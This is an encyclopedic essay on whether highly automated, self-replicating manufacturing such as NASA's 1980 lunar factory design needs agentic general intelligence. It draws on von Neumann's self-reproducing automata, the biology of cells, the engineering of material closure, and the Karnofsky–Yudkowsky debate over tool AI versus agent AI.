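# Does powerful automated manufacturing require agentic general intelligence?

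## What the question asks

Automated manufacturing is production in which machines rather than people shape materials and assemble products. Its most ambitious form, so far only a proposal, is a factory that can make a very wide range of goods, including more factories, with few or no people on site. Writers on technology and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would have to control such a factory. Some think more advanced versions of today's industrial control systems would be enough. Others think it would take an agentic general intelligence, a system that can learn almost any task and pursues goals in the world through its own actions.

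### A factory on the Moon

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) presents a design for such a factory on the Moon, which a NASA study group worked out at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. It begins with a "seed" of 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots unpack the seed, melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs and raise a canopy of solar cells above it. Mining robots strip the surrounding soil and haul it to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. A fabrication section casts and cuts parts, and an assembly section puts them together into products for people or additions to the factory. Unpacking takes a year, after which the factory makes its own weight in new equipment every working year.

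In engineering, a self-replicating system is a machine, or a set of machines, that can make a working copy of itself from given inputs. Nobody has built one on this scale, and Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, still described factories where robots build robots as science fiction. Part of this idea is now in the business plan of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which intends to make AI satellites on the Moon from lunar materials and chips shipped from Earth, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*. Musk told investors in August 2026 that robots would largely staff these factories, as Kovac reported in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*.

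A factory like NASA's has seven jobs to get done, and there is no reason to assume that they all call for the same kind of intelligence:

1. Copying: following a stored description of the factory to build another one, then giving the new factory its own copy of the description.
2. Making parts: turning soil into every casting, wire and circuit that the description lists.
3. Running and recovering: scheduling the work, inspecting the output and repairing what breaks.
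4. Coping with the unexpected: handling ground, obstacles and accidents that nobody listed beforehand.
5. Designing: working out a new product, or a better factory.
6. Experimenting: finding out by trial whether a new material or process works.
7. Deciding what to build: choosing between more factories and more products, and choosing which products.

The NASA group had the on-site computer manage everything from copying the factory to handling emergencies. The plan involves little experimentation, because the seed relies on established processing techniques. Improved designs could come from Earth by remote control, and demand would determine when the factory stopped growing and started producing. The group also described versions with less intelligence on the Moon and more on Earth. Operators on Earth could steer the machines directly or supervise a computer that handled the routine work.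 The factory would still replicate, but people would supply the information from outside.

The Moon factory's basalt floor, together with a grid of radio beacons that the robots use to locate themselves, turns raw ground into a structured environment, a workplace prepared so that parts, positions and events vary little. An open world is an environment nobody has prepared, where no one can list all the materials, obstacles and faults in advance. The factory turns open world into structured environment as it grows, so a robot at its edge has a harder task than a robot on the floor.

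### Three measures of power

"Powerful" may refer to the range of products a manufacturing system makes, how fast it grows, or how little it depends on people.

A manufacturing system's range can be as narrow as a single product or as wide as anything that can be described and made from the available materials. The NASA group aimed near the wide end, while SpaceX's plan is for one main product.

The startling numbers come from growth. If each factory builds one copy of itself per working year, the number of factories doubles every year. Including a first year for setup, reaching N factories takes T = 1 + log₂ N years. Ten years give 512 factories and an output of 51,200 tons a year. The NASA group also considered a faster scheme in which all existing factories work together on each new one. The first takes a year, the next half a year, and the next a third, so T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.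 Under this scheme, ten years give 12,367 factories and 1.2 million tons a year, and eighteen give about 3.7 billion tons a year, close to the group's figure for the industrial output of all humanity. The group's table allows two calendar years for each working year, so eighteen working years take thirty-six calendar years. All these results assume a replication time of one working year, and the group itself called the design's figures crude estimates.

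The supply of inputs limits growth too. Musk has also promised a "self-growing city" on the Moon. *Musk Wants a Self-Growing Moon City in 10 Years* (Rabie, 2026) reports a calculation that more than a million inhabitants would exhaust the Moon's estimated water ice in a little over two years.

Independence is the hardest of the three to measure, since every machine depends on something. In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed looking at a self-replicating machine's frame (*Rahmen*), meaning everything its surroundings must supply, from raw materials and energy to tools, finished parts and information. A machine with a simpler frame is more independent. Zuse suspected that the most useful designs would leave information and control in the frame, according to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of such machines. The NASA group used the word closure for the degree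 to which a production system can supply everything needed to make itself, and divided it into matter, energy and information. Parts that the system cannot make, such as the chips in SpaceX's plan, are called vitamin parts. A factory can come close to closure in matter and energy and still take all its instructions from Earth. The dispute about intelligence is mostly about closure in information.

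A system can score very high on one of these measures and near zero on another. A car plant turns out enormous quantities of goods but never produces another car plant. Bacteria in a warm broth double in well under an hour without human help, but make little except more bacteria. So fast growth alone does not require intelligence of any sort. Making a wider range of products takes more design work, because somebody or something has to work out each new product. A more independent system has to do more of what people would otherwise have done, which is a good deal in an open world.

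### General and agentic

A system is narrow if it is competent only at a fixed family of tasks. It is general if it can become competent at most tasks, including ones its makers did not foresee. It is agentic if it chooses and carries out many steps based on their expected effect on a goal, without anyone approving each step. These definitions allow both narrow and general systems to be either agentic or non-agentic.

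| | Not agentic | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A route planner, which finds a good road and displays it | A self-driving taxi, which chooses and performs manoeuvres until it reaches the address |
| **General** | A system that drafts a sound plan for almost any task and leaves people to carry it out | A human plant manager, or an AI system doing the whole of that job alone |

These categories have no sharp boundaries. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a separate dimension on which AI agents can vary. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also object to a simple split between narrow and general and use five levels instead, the highest covering the full range of human cognitive tasks. But their definition of an agent already includes some breadth. In the version that *Human Attribution of Causality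 to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts, an agent performs goal-directed actions "across multiple domains" with limited external control. Starting from that wording makes it harder to see how a factory could have agency without generality.

Thermostats are the standard borderline case of agency. A thermostat has a target, senses the room temperature and switches the heating on and off by itself, which some definitions in AI count as agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes this and defends a stricter standard, under which an agent deliberates using a world model, an internal representation that predicts what follows from an action. The thermostat also fails the minimum standard for agenthood in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), because it only compares the current temperature with the set point. Definitions vary partly because AI researchers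 use the word more loosely than people who study human agency do, a difference that *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out.

The thermostat is not quite an agent by the definition used here, since it neither predicts anything nor chooses among sequences of steps. A modest improvement would make it one. Many chemical plants use controllers that simulate the next stretch of a process under different settings, apply the settings with the best predicted result, and start again moments later. Such a controller contains a planner, a procedure that searches over sequences of actions and selects one by its predicted outcome, and no one approves each move. It is a narrow agent, and nobody worries about it. Advanced factories will therefore contain some agency, and the dispute is about whether they need generality and agency in the same system.

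### Four meanings of "require"

The strongest reading is logical necessity, meaning that no system without an agentic general intelligence could do the work, even with unlimited time and memory. A single coherent counterexample refutes this claim, however far-fetched. One is a gigantic table that pairs every sequence of sensor readings the factory could receive with the right response. The table could run the factory without having goals or learning anything.

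Nobody could write that table, so its possibility in principle is little help to an engineer. Necessity in practice depends on whether people with limited money and knowledge could manage without an agentic general intelligence. The question can also be about cost. A remotely controlled factory on the Moon may be feasible but less competitive than one that runs itself, because it needs shifts of operators and a signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back. Finally, the question can be about which route is most likely, which depends on rivalry, law and habit as well as price. The essayist Gwern Branwen, for example, has argued that users will turn to agents because agents perform better.

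If agentic general intelligence were necessary, in logic or in practice, that would also settle the two weaker questions for anyone who built such a factory. Otherwise, the answers are independent. Showing that narrow control could run the Moon factory would leave open whether anyone would choose it. Evidence that companies are handing their plants to general agents would show what sells, but not that the plants need such agents. Even the cheapest route need not be the most likely, since a regulator may forbid it and a company in a race may pay extra for speed.

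### Tool AI and agent AI

The argument over whether advanced AI has to be agentic took its best-known form in 2012. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had been assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute's writers assumed an AGI would act in the world to maximise something. Ordinary software does not work like that. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

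Karnofsky illustrated the distinction between tools and agents with two short programs. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool reports A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out, and the argument isn't limited to narrow software. Karnofsky thought a general system in tool form, a "tool-AGI", was possible and should be the default expectation. In later usage based on this proposal, tool AI returns answers, designs or plans and leaves action to people, while agent AI acts in the world itself to bring about a result.

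Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied within months. He did not deny that a tool could exist, but argued that leaving out the last step removes much less than it appears to. A general tool still needs a world model, a planner, some grasp of what the user wants and a way of explaining itself, and each of these can go wrong. The planner cannot examine every possible plan, so the plans it offers depend on the shortcuts in its search, and the user may be unable to check them. Suppose the tool presents a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If no human can verify how the protein folds, approving the plan means trusting the tool's prediction. Requiring plans that people can understand creates another problem, because the system is then selecting outputs for their effect on what people believe.

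Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software, arguing that most programs never ask permission. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without consulting anyone, and factory robots aren't bracelets that blink to tell a human worker where to move. Designers involve a person when the advice is worth the delay, though it often isn't.

The two positions overlap more than their tone suggests when compared against the four meanings of "require". Karnofsky made a claim about what is possible and a forecast about how software normally develops. Yudkowsky disputed the forecast and doubted that a planning tool would be safe, but left open whether it might be the best design. In an earlier essay, which Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky came closer to arguing for necessity, writing that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to plan what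 to learn and where to look. Karnofsky found this vague. The proposed tool takes its data as given and can recommend that people collect more where that would help. That is a fair answer for a route planner but a weaker one for a laboratory, where collecting data means acting on the physical world thousands of times.

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, had raised another objection a year earlier in calls and emails with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He pointed out that a tool is easy to turn into an agent by writing a trivial "master" program that asks the tool for the best next action, carries it out and asks again. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive a car unless the owner connects the two, which is neither easy nor tempting. Self-driving taxis, which rely on much the same connection, have since become an ordinary product. Karnofsky's reply still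 holds as a point about possibility, because someone has to choose to make the connection, but it has turned out badly as a prediction about what people would be tempted to do.

Manufacturing is a good test because it is a hard case for both sides. Most of what a factory does is routine, and machines with no general intelligence already do it, but a factory also acts on the world all day, which seems to be more than a system that only gives advice could do. Inventing a new kind of factory seems quite different from running one. Yudkowsky listed the design of a nanomachine among the feats that would demand far more than a simple prediction algorithm. K. Eric Drexler has contributed to the literature on both manufacturing and AI. He proposed factories that assemble products from molecules, and later argued that many bounded AI services could together cover what a general agent does.

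Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argued that replication needs little intelligence by comparing the information in known replicators with the information in a mind. Descriptions of mechanical, software and biological replicators take at most 10² to 10¹² bits, whereas a common estimate for the human brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits, at about one bit per synapse. NASA's Moon factory would take about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bits, or 34 gigabytes. Freitas and Merkle concluded that a replicator would be unlikely to carry an AI on board unless its designers particularly wanted one.

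This is a strong argument about copying, but it doesn't apply to the other jobs, because the length of a description doesn't show how much intelligence went into writing it. Freitas and Merkle also expected that people could build basic multifunctional replicators long before they could build an AI. Instead, AI came first, and anyone who starts building a Moon factory now can buy capable general-purpose AI systems before the first robot lands, whether or not the factory needs them.

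## Copying from a stored description

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. He explained the scheme in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks published the lectures in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), after von Neumann's death.

Von Neumann wanted to show that machines could build machines as complicated as themselves, and eventually more complicated ones, as living things do. Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated. But it seemed equally obvious to him that each generation of machines would have to be simpler than its parent, because a machine that builds another must in general contain a full description of it, plus rules for building it. Machine tools, for example, are more complicated than the parts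 people make with them.

### One tape, used twice

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. About a dozen kinds of parts are enough, such as girders, "muscles" that contract on a signal, devices that weld or cut joints, and a few simple logic elements. A chain of girders serves as a tape, where a side-piece at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0. A description of any machine X made of these parts, written φ(X), fits on such a tape.

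The machine has three units. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, sets out their work in symbols:

- The constructor, A, builds X from loose parts when it receives φ(X): A + φ(X) → A + φ(X) + X. Because it can build anything that the tape can describe, it is a universal constructor.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape it receives: B + φ(X) → B + φ(X) + φ(X).
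- The controller, C, switches A and B on in turn, attaches the new tape to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

Together they turn one tape into a machine with its own tape: (A + B + C) + φ(X) → (A + B + C) + φ(X) + X + φ(X). Since X can be any machine, it can be A + B + C, and then the result is two complete copies of what was there at the start:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → 2 × [(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)]

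In von Neumann's own version the constructor destroys the tape as it reads, so the copier has to run first and make a spare.

None of the three units can reproduce alone. A copier only copies tapes. A constructor with a tape describing itself will build a second constructor, but as Doubrovinski (2026) points out in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, the second has no tape and so cannot build another.

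Von Neumann's copier duplicates the marks on the tape without interpreting them, so the tape has to describe only the machine. Jun, Si and colleagues (2017) explain in *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* why the universal constructor does not build the new tape as well. If it built the tape by following instructions, the tape would need a section describing the tape, that section would need its own description, and so on without end.

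He also answered the concern that the argument is circular because the tape describes a machine that includes the unit handling the tape. An engineer can first design A, B and C to work with any X, then choose A + B + C as the X. However, the machine must be one of the things its own constructor can build, a condition Sayama calls "by no means trivial". For instance, a machine that welds its joints with a laser fails this condition if it cannot make lasers.

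### A machine of four blocks

A toy example illustrates the two uses of the tape. An imaginary machine has four blocks in a row: a reader, a hand, a duplicator and a timer. The reader and the hand form the constructor, the duplicator is the copier and the timer is the controller. Beside the machine are bins of spare blocks, numbered 1 to 4 in the same order, and trays of numbered beads. The tape is a string of four beads, 1-2-3-4.

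1. The timer starts the reader, which moves to bead 1. The hand takes a block from bin 1, which is a reader, and sets it down.
2. The reader moves along beads 2, 3 and 4, and the hand adds a hand, a duplicator and a timer to the row. A second machine now stands there without a tape.
3. The timer stops the reader and starts the duplicator, which goes along the same string. For each bead it threads another with the same number, and ends with a new string, 1-2-3-4.
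4. The timer clips the new string to the new machine and switches it on.

Bead 3 made the hand fetch a duplicator during the building pass, but made the duplicator fetch another bead 3 during the copying pass.

Without the duplicator, the hand would also have to build the new string, using one bead for every item it fetches. A string of L beads would then need to list the three remaining blocks and all L beads of the new string, so L = 3 + L, which no finite number satisfies.

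Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own text. In Freitas and Merkle's English version, the command "Print the following statement twice, the second time in quotes" is followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who carries it out reproduces the whole text, because the first printing of the quoted words gives the command and the second gives the quotation.

The toy machine can also make products. If we add a bin of lamps, number 5, and lengthen the string to 1-2-3-4-5, the offspring and all its descendants will have a lamp attached. Von Neumann included such by-products in his scheme, and they turn a self-copier into a manufacturing system. Errors in the string can be inherited. If bead 5 changes to a 6, and bin 6 holds bells, later generations carry bells instead of lamps. If bead 3 changes to a 5, the offspring has a lamp where its duplicator should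 be and cannot pass on a string. A scratch on the parent's hand is not inherited, because the offspring's hand comes fresh from the bin.

The machine's next movement depends on the bead in front of it and on which pass the timer has reached. It makes no predictions, and it has no world model that includes a finished machine and no planner to compare making another copy with doing something more useful. If someone filled the bins with the wrong blocks, it would assemble scrap and then copy the tape as usual. In this respect it is less of an agent than a thermostat, which responds to the results of its own heating.

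Von Neumann's design is slightly more discriminating because it has to identify the parts that drift past. For example, it might test a part by sending a signal into it, since a logic element will transmit the signal and a girder will not. If the part is wrong, the machine throws it back and tries another. The machine compares each part with a code, but it never compares possible futures with each other.

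Copying the description of a Moon factory takes longer than copying the description of a lamp, but it requires no more understanding. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), a paper on an approach to physics based on which transformations are possible, states more generally that accurate copying depends on the physical form of the information and not on what it encodes.

Even the switch from growth to production, which managers would decide on in an ordinary factory, can be automatic. Ewaschuk and Turney (2005), in *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing*, simulated four types of tiny machine drifting in a liquid, each following fixed rules. A "seed" strand of linked machines gathers free machines alongside it until they form a second strand, which then breaks away. The user chooses the order of machines in the seed, which determines the shape of the product. A counter tracks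 how long a strand has gone without meeting a free machine. When the count gets high enough, the strand stops replicating and folds into a polygon, and the polygons join into a mesh.

Replication also doesn't need much computing power. Von Neumann worked out his scheme in detail only for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, the machine and its tape took up about 200,000 cells and included a general-purpose computer. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton showed that a loop of 86 cells could copy itself without such a computer, and Freitas and Merkle report a later loop of only five cells.

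The ability to run any computation is also not enough for replication, because a computer must be able to build another one next to it. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a grid that can run any computation but in which nothing can replicate in a non-trivial way. Its computing units halt whenever they touch territory that another unit has marked, so no unit can pass on its information.

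### What has to be there already

The scheme is simple partly because von Neumann left a lot out. He admitted that by starting from ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He thought choosing the parts was a matter of common sense. Parts as capable as whole organisms would leave nothing to explain, while starting from single atoms would get the theorist lost in chemistry. He also postponed the question of energy.

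Two figures in Freitas and Merkle's book suggest how much the parts matter. In 1961 the engineer Marcel Golay estimated that a machine that takes all its parts from bins and assembles a copy of itself needs about 1,500 bits of information. NASA's Moon factory, which has to make its parts from soil, needs about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bits, nearly 200 million times as many. Assembly accounts for very little of the information in a factory that supplies its own parts, which is why closure is a separate and harder problem than copying.

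The scheme also assumes that little goes wrong. Von Neumann noted that a random change in A, B or C will usually prevent the machine from reproducing properly, and his design cannot repair itself. The tape is easier to protect from copying errors than bearings and arms are from wear and breakage. If each bit has a probability ε of changing during copying, a tape of N bits is copied perfectly with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−Nε). For the Moon factory's description, one error per ten billion bits would mean 27 errors in an average copy. At one error per trillion bits, about three in four copies would be perfect. Engineers can reach such rates with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a fixed calculation can find and reverse mistakes.

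Finally, somebody has to write the description. *From Idea to Reality* compares von Neumann's machine to an enormous Lego kit that can read, follow and copy its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego. Von Neumann did not address how anyone would come to have such a kit. Copying a design does not improve it, except by accident, so the scheme does not explain how the design work gets done.

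### The cell as a working example

Jun and colleagues say that every known cell follows von Neumann's plan. DNA is the tape. The enzyme DNA polymerase and its helper proteins copy the tape without interpreting it, and other machinery reads it to build proteins. Von Neumann distinguished these two uses of the tape before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

In a cell, the constructor is a group of machines that can together build every member of the group, although no member can build itself. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, cannot make the RNA that forms their own working core. RNA polymerase makes that RNA by transcribing DNA, and ribosomes make the proteins that RNA polymerase consists of. A factory could also use specialised machines, as long as the set as a whole can make everything in it.

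The bacterium *E. coli* reproduces using about 4.5 million base pairs of DNA, or roughly one megabyte at two bits per pair. The cell contains nothing that could represent the finished daughter cell or have the goal of making one.

Jun and colleagues list three things a cell needs that von Neumann's model lacks: a schedule, an account of physical limits, and a control system that responds to conditions inside and outside the cell. Cells control themselves through chemistry. For instance, some molecules block a gene until a particular signal arrives. Cells can also overlap generations by starting a new round of DNA copying before the previous round has finished. The same overlap could speed up a self-replicating factory, but in the mathematical model Jun and colleagues use, doubling twice as fast requires four times as much work in progress if the slowest chain of steps takes a fixed time.

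DNA does nothing on its own. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had thought of the chromosomes as both plan and builder, but *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's objection that the code contains "only a description of the executive function". This raises the question of where the first builder came from. Jun and colleagues compare it to an old rabbinical puzzle about who made the first pair of tongs, given that smiths need tongs to make tongs. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen similarly argued against von Neumann that a universal constructor could never arise naturally, because only another universal constructor could build it. The usual reply is that the first constructor could have been crude. A crude constructor with a slightly faulty tape will sometimes produce a better one, which selection then favors.

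If that is right, no one wrote the cell's description. Mutation changes it at random, and the changes that help their carriers reproduce become more common. No one has to foresee which changes will help. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) reports a similar process in software. Over a million rounds, programs that began as random bytes came to replicate themselves and to solve polynomial problems. The researchers supplied mutation and let programs with correct answers interact more often, but they provided no procedure for copying a program.

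Evolution therefore shows that a complex design doesn't logically require a planner, but it is far too slow for designing factories. Freitas and Merkle date the first replicators to about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, even with chemical reactions taking place across the whole planet. Bacteria that divide every half hour go through a hundred generations in about two days, but factories that take a year to replicate would need a century, and most of the mutant factories wouldn't work. Testing variants in simulation would avoid this delay and waste, but someone would first have to build an accurate simulator.

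### Do replicators need AI?

Freitas and Merkle's comparison of replicators with minds covered processing speed as well as storage. They gave these estimates in 2004:

| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Artificial red blood cell (proposed) | about 10³ |
| Artificial white blood cell (proposed) | about 10⁶ |
| Cell-repair robot (proposed) | 10⁶ to 10⁹ |
| Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 | about 10¹² |
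| Human-equivalent AI | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |

Even the cell-repair robots need at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power of a human-equivalent AI. Freitas and Merkle added that all existing classes of industrial machinery fall far below that level. An AI on board would also make a replicator more complicated, harder to design and more dangerous.

Their conclusion that a replicator needs no AI on board is sound, but the toy machine supports it better than these numbers do. The first three rows describe medical robots, which carry gases, destroy microbes or mend cells but don't build factories. Computing power has also become cheap. A high-end AI chip now performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second. It wouldn't fit into an artificial blood cell, but it would be a trivial addition to 100 tons of equipment on the Moon.

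The storage comparison depends heavily on which estimate of the mind one uses. Freitas and Merkle cite the estimate of one bit per synapse, but also one of only 1.6 × 10⁹ bits, about 200 megabytes, for everything a person can consciously recall. NASA's factory needs well over a hundred times that much storage. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told them that a mind might fit on a compact disc. By these lower estimates, a large replicator takes more storage than a mind, so the comparison can't show that replication is simpler than a mind.

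Freitas and Merkle's smallest replicators are programs of 16 to 808 bits that rely heavily on their surroundings. The 808-bit example is a 101-byte C program that prints its own text. The 16-bit example, "1 LIST", runs on a Commodore PET, a home computer of the 1970s. LIST is the PET's built-in command for displaying whatever program is in its memory. The computer copies these two bytes much as a photocopier copies a page, and Doubrovinski's definition of self-reproduction excludes objects that their environment merely copies. To measure this dependence, Freitas and Merkle propose dividing the length of the replicator's description by the average length of the descriptions of its parts. A low ratio means that the parts and surroundings hold most of the information. The ratio would be low for "1 LIST" because a full description of the LIST command would have to include the computer that runs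 it.

A recent experiment shows how much a host can help a replicator. *Computational Life* (2024), from researchers at Google and the University of Chicago, found that self-replicating programs tend to arise when random programs run together and overwrite one another. In *BFF* (2026), Knierim, Versari and colleagues tested whether the interaction was necessary. They generated random strings of 64 bytes and tested each one for self-replication. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible strings, and on average one in 29 million passed. Replicators are that common because the language has an instruction for copying a byte, and four bytes are enough for a working copy loop. The first replicator appeared after about 5 million tests when programs interacted, but after only 94,000 when the researchers dropped the interaction and made useful bytes more likely in the random strings.

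These results also show that descriptions of the same length can take very different amounts of work to find. Every description is 512 bits long, but finding one that works takes 29 million trials with no knowledge of the language and 94,000 with a little. A programmer who knows the language well could write one without any random trials.

Freitas and Merkle's forecast that replicators would come before AI seemed reasonable at the time. They believed that the technology for self-replicating hardware already existed, and could point to small Lego-based robots that had assembled copies of themselves in a laboratory. They also cited natural history, in which the first replicators preceded human intelligence by more than three billion years. But natural selection works only on things that already reproduce, so it could not have produced a mind first. Engineers could develop AI first, using chips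 from existing factories, whereas a general-purpose replicator has to include a chip factory or have its chips delivered. Freitas and Merkle had thought of AI as something that would make a replicator harder to design. AI can now help with the design, and the designers can still leave it out of the finished machine.

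## Making every part from raw inputs

Von Neumann's machine found its girders and logic elements floating around it. A factory on the Moon has only soil and sunlight, so it must make every part it contains or receive the missing ones from outside. Each of the NASA group's three kinds of closure comes down to a question:

- Matter closure: can the factory process and shape matter in every way needed to build itself?
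- Energy closure: can it generate enough energy, in the right forms, to power the work?
- Information closure: can it command and control all the processes involved?

A completely closed factory would still take in soil and sunlight, but would find and handle them without help. The three kinds of closure depend on one another, because a factory that runs on sunlight has to make its own solar cells, and one that controls itself has to make its own computers.

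Some definitions of self-reproduction are less strict. For example, Hewitt's *Construction of Solar Power Satellites and Space Habitats via Self-Reproducing Manufacturing Facilities* allows a self-reproducing factory to receive some finished equipment from elsewhere.

### Finding the gaps

To test a design for matter closure, an engineer can imagine taking the factory apart, down to the screws and washers, and ask whether the factory could make each piece. Qualitative closure means that the factory can make every kind of part, quantitative closure that it can make enough of each, and throughput closure that it can make them fast enough. Suppose one machine finishes a chip every minute, and a copy of the factory needs a million chips. The machine makes about 526,000 chips a year, so a factory that must replicate in a year needs a second chip machine, which also has to be added to the parts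 list.

The NASA group's procedure for reaching closure has eleven questions, including whether the factory can assemble all its machines, make all their parts, extract all the materials and mine all the minerals, and whether it can transport, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything. The engineer asks each question three times, to check that the factory can handle every item, in sufficient quantity, and fast enough. If the factory can't make something, or can't make enough of it, the engineer adds a machine that can. If production is too slow, the engineer changes the machine or allows more time for replication.

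Each new machine can open new gaps. Suppose a first design contains electric motors but has no way to insulate their wire. The engineer could add two machines from the NASA design, one that spins basalt into thread and another that wraps the thread around aluminium wire. Both presumably need motors, which are already on the list. But if the spinner also needs a heat-resistant nozzle that nothing else in the factory uses, the engineer has to add a way of making nozzles and check what that requires. The engineer repeats this process until a complete pass finds no gaps, then removes surplus capacity in a second round.

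Making each part may require new parts, so the list of parts to make might never end. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the list grows forever if each part requires, on average, one or more new parts. If the average is a number r below 1, a list of N parts grows to N(1 + r + r² + …) = N/(1 − r). With r = 0.5 the list doubles, and with r = 0.9 it grows tenfold. In a real factory r should fall as the list gets longer, because machines have many parts in common and one lathe can make many kinds of shaft. The NASA study includes a similar argument by the engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, who concluded that a finite set of machines can make every existing machine. But a finite set can still be enormous, and nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient one.

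Designing for closure is also circular. Engineers normally know what a factory has to make before they design it, but this factory has to make its own parts, which depend on the design. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* compares the task to solving a system of equations by repeated approximation. Freitas and Merkle compare it to writing a sentence that correctly states how many times it uses each letter. Changing "ten" to "eleven" adds two e's, so the stated count of e's has to change, which can change the counts of other letters. Computer programs have found such sentences by trying a set of counts, checking it and correcting the errors.

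Closure engineering therefore needs a lot of bookkeeping, which narrow software can do. But the NASA procedure for a missing item is only to add a machine that makes it, so someone still has to think of that machine, such as the basalt spinner.

### What the seed factory contains

The NASA group estimated the mass of each part of its seed factory:

| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
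| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Parts fabrication, including electronics | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and transport | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Radio beacons | 1 |
| **Total** | **63.1 to 145.6** |

The seed would measure 120 metres across and draw about 1.7 megawatts. The group chose its headline figures of 100 tons and one year first, then checked that the estimates in this table were consistent with them. A hundred tons seemed a plausible load for NASA to launch and was within the range of earlier proposals. A much smaller seed would have needed a different design, because some equipment does not shrink well. For instance, the smallest practical acid plant for extracting the elements weighs about a ton. Chemical processing accounts for about three-quarters of the uncertainty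 in the total.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the group aimed for 100% closure in matter and energy, including on-site chip manufacturing, but not necessarily in information. It pursued matter closure mainly by designing the factory to need fewer elements. For each element n, the group calculated an extraction ratio, the mass of soil the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory:

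Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the group took to be 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, and copper only 14.4 parts per million. If aluminium were 1% of the factory's mass, getting it would take 0.16 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The same share of copper would take about 750 kilograms, so there is good reason to use aluminium for the wire.

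If the plant extracts all the elements from the same soil, the scarcest one determines how much it must dig. The group compared three mixtures:

| Mixture | Elements | Soil per kilogram of product |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simplified list of materials people use, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The Moon factory | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90% closure. Closing the remaining gap meant digging ten to a thousand times as much soil, so the group advised that importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper.

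The group went into much less detail about the factory's intelligence. Its chapter opens by proposing a remotely controlled factory, but the group concentrated on a fully autonomous one because that was the harder technical problem. It also considered letting people live in the factory and help it reproduce. In the autonomous design, a central computer would direct a computer in each sector, which would direct the machines below it. The group estimated that the software to operate everything would take about 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes, but nobody had written that software. The system also had to respond instantly to unexpected events, which could require almost any amount of intelligence. The study is therefore better evidence about matter closure than about information closure.

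### Why microchips head the list

Earlier studies concluded that 90–96% matter closure was attainable. The remaining 4–10% would be imported as vitamin parts, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. But these figures were for factories that made something other than themselves.

Smith (1980), in *Off Planet Industry*, describes one of the designs behind them, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology factory that would turn lunar materials into one giant solar power satellite a year. About 4,400 of the 100,000 tons leaving the factory would come from Earth, making its output roughly 96% lunar. Final assembly would add another 3,400 tons of Earth-made components, lowering the lunar share of the finished satellite to roughly 90%. Most of the imported material would be parts for klystrons, the tubes that generate the satellite's microwave beam. The 96% figure doesn't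 show that a factory could make 96% of itself, because a satellite with vast areas of identical solar cells is easier to make than a factory full of different machines.

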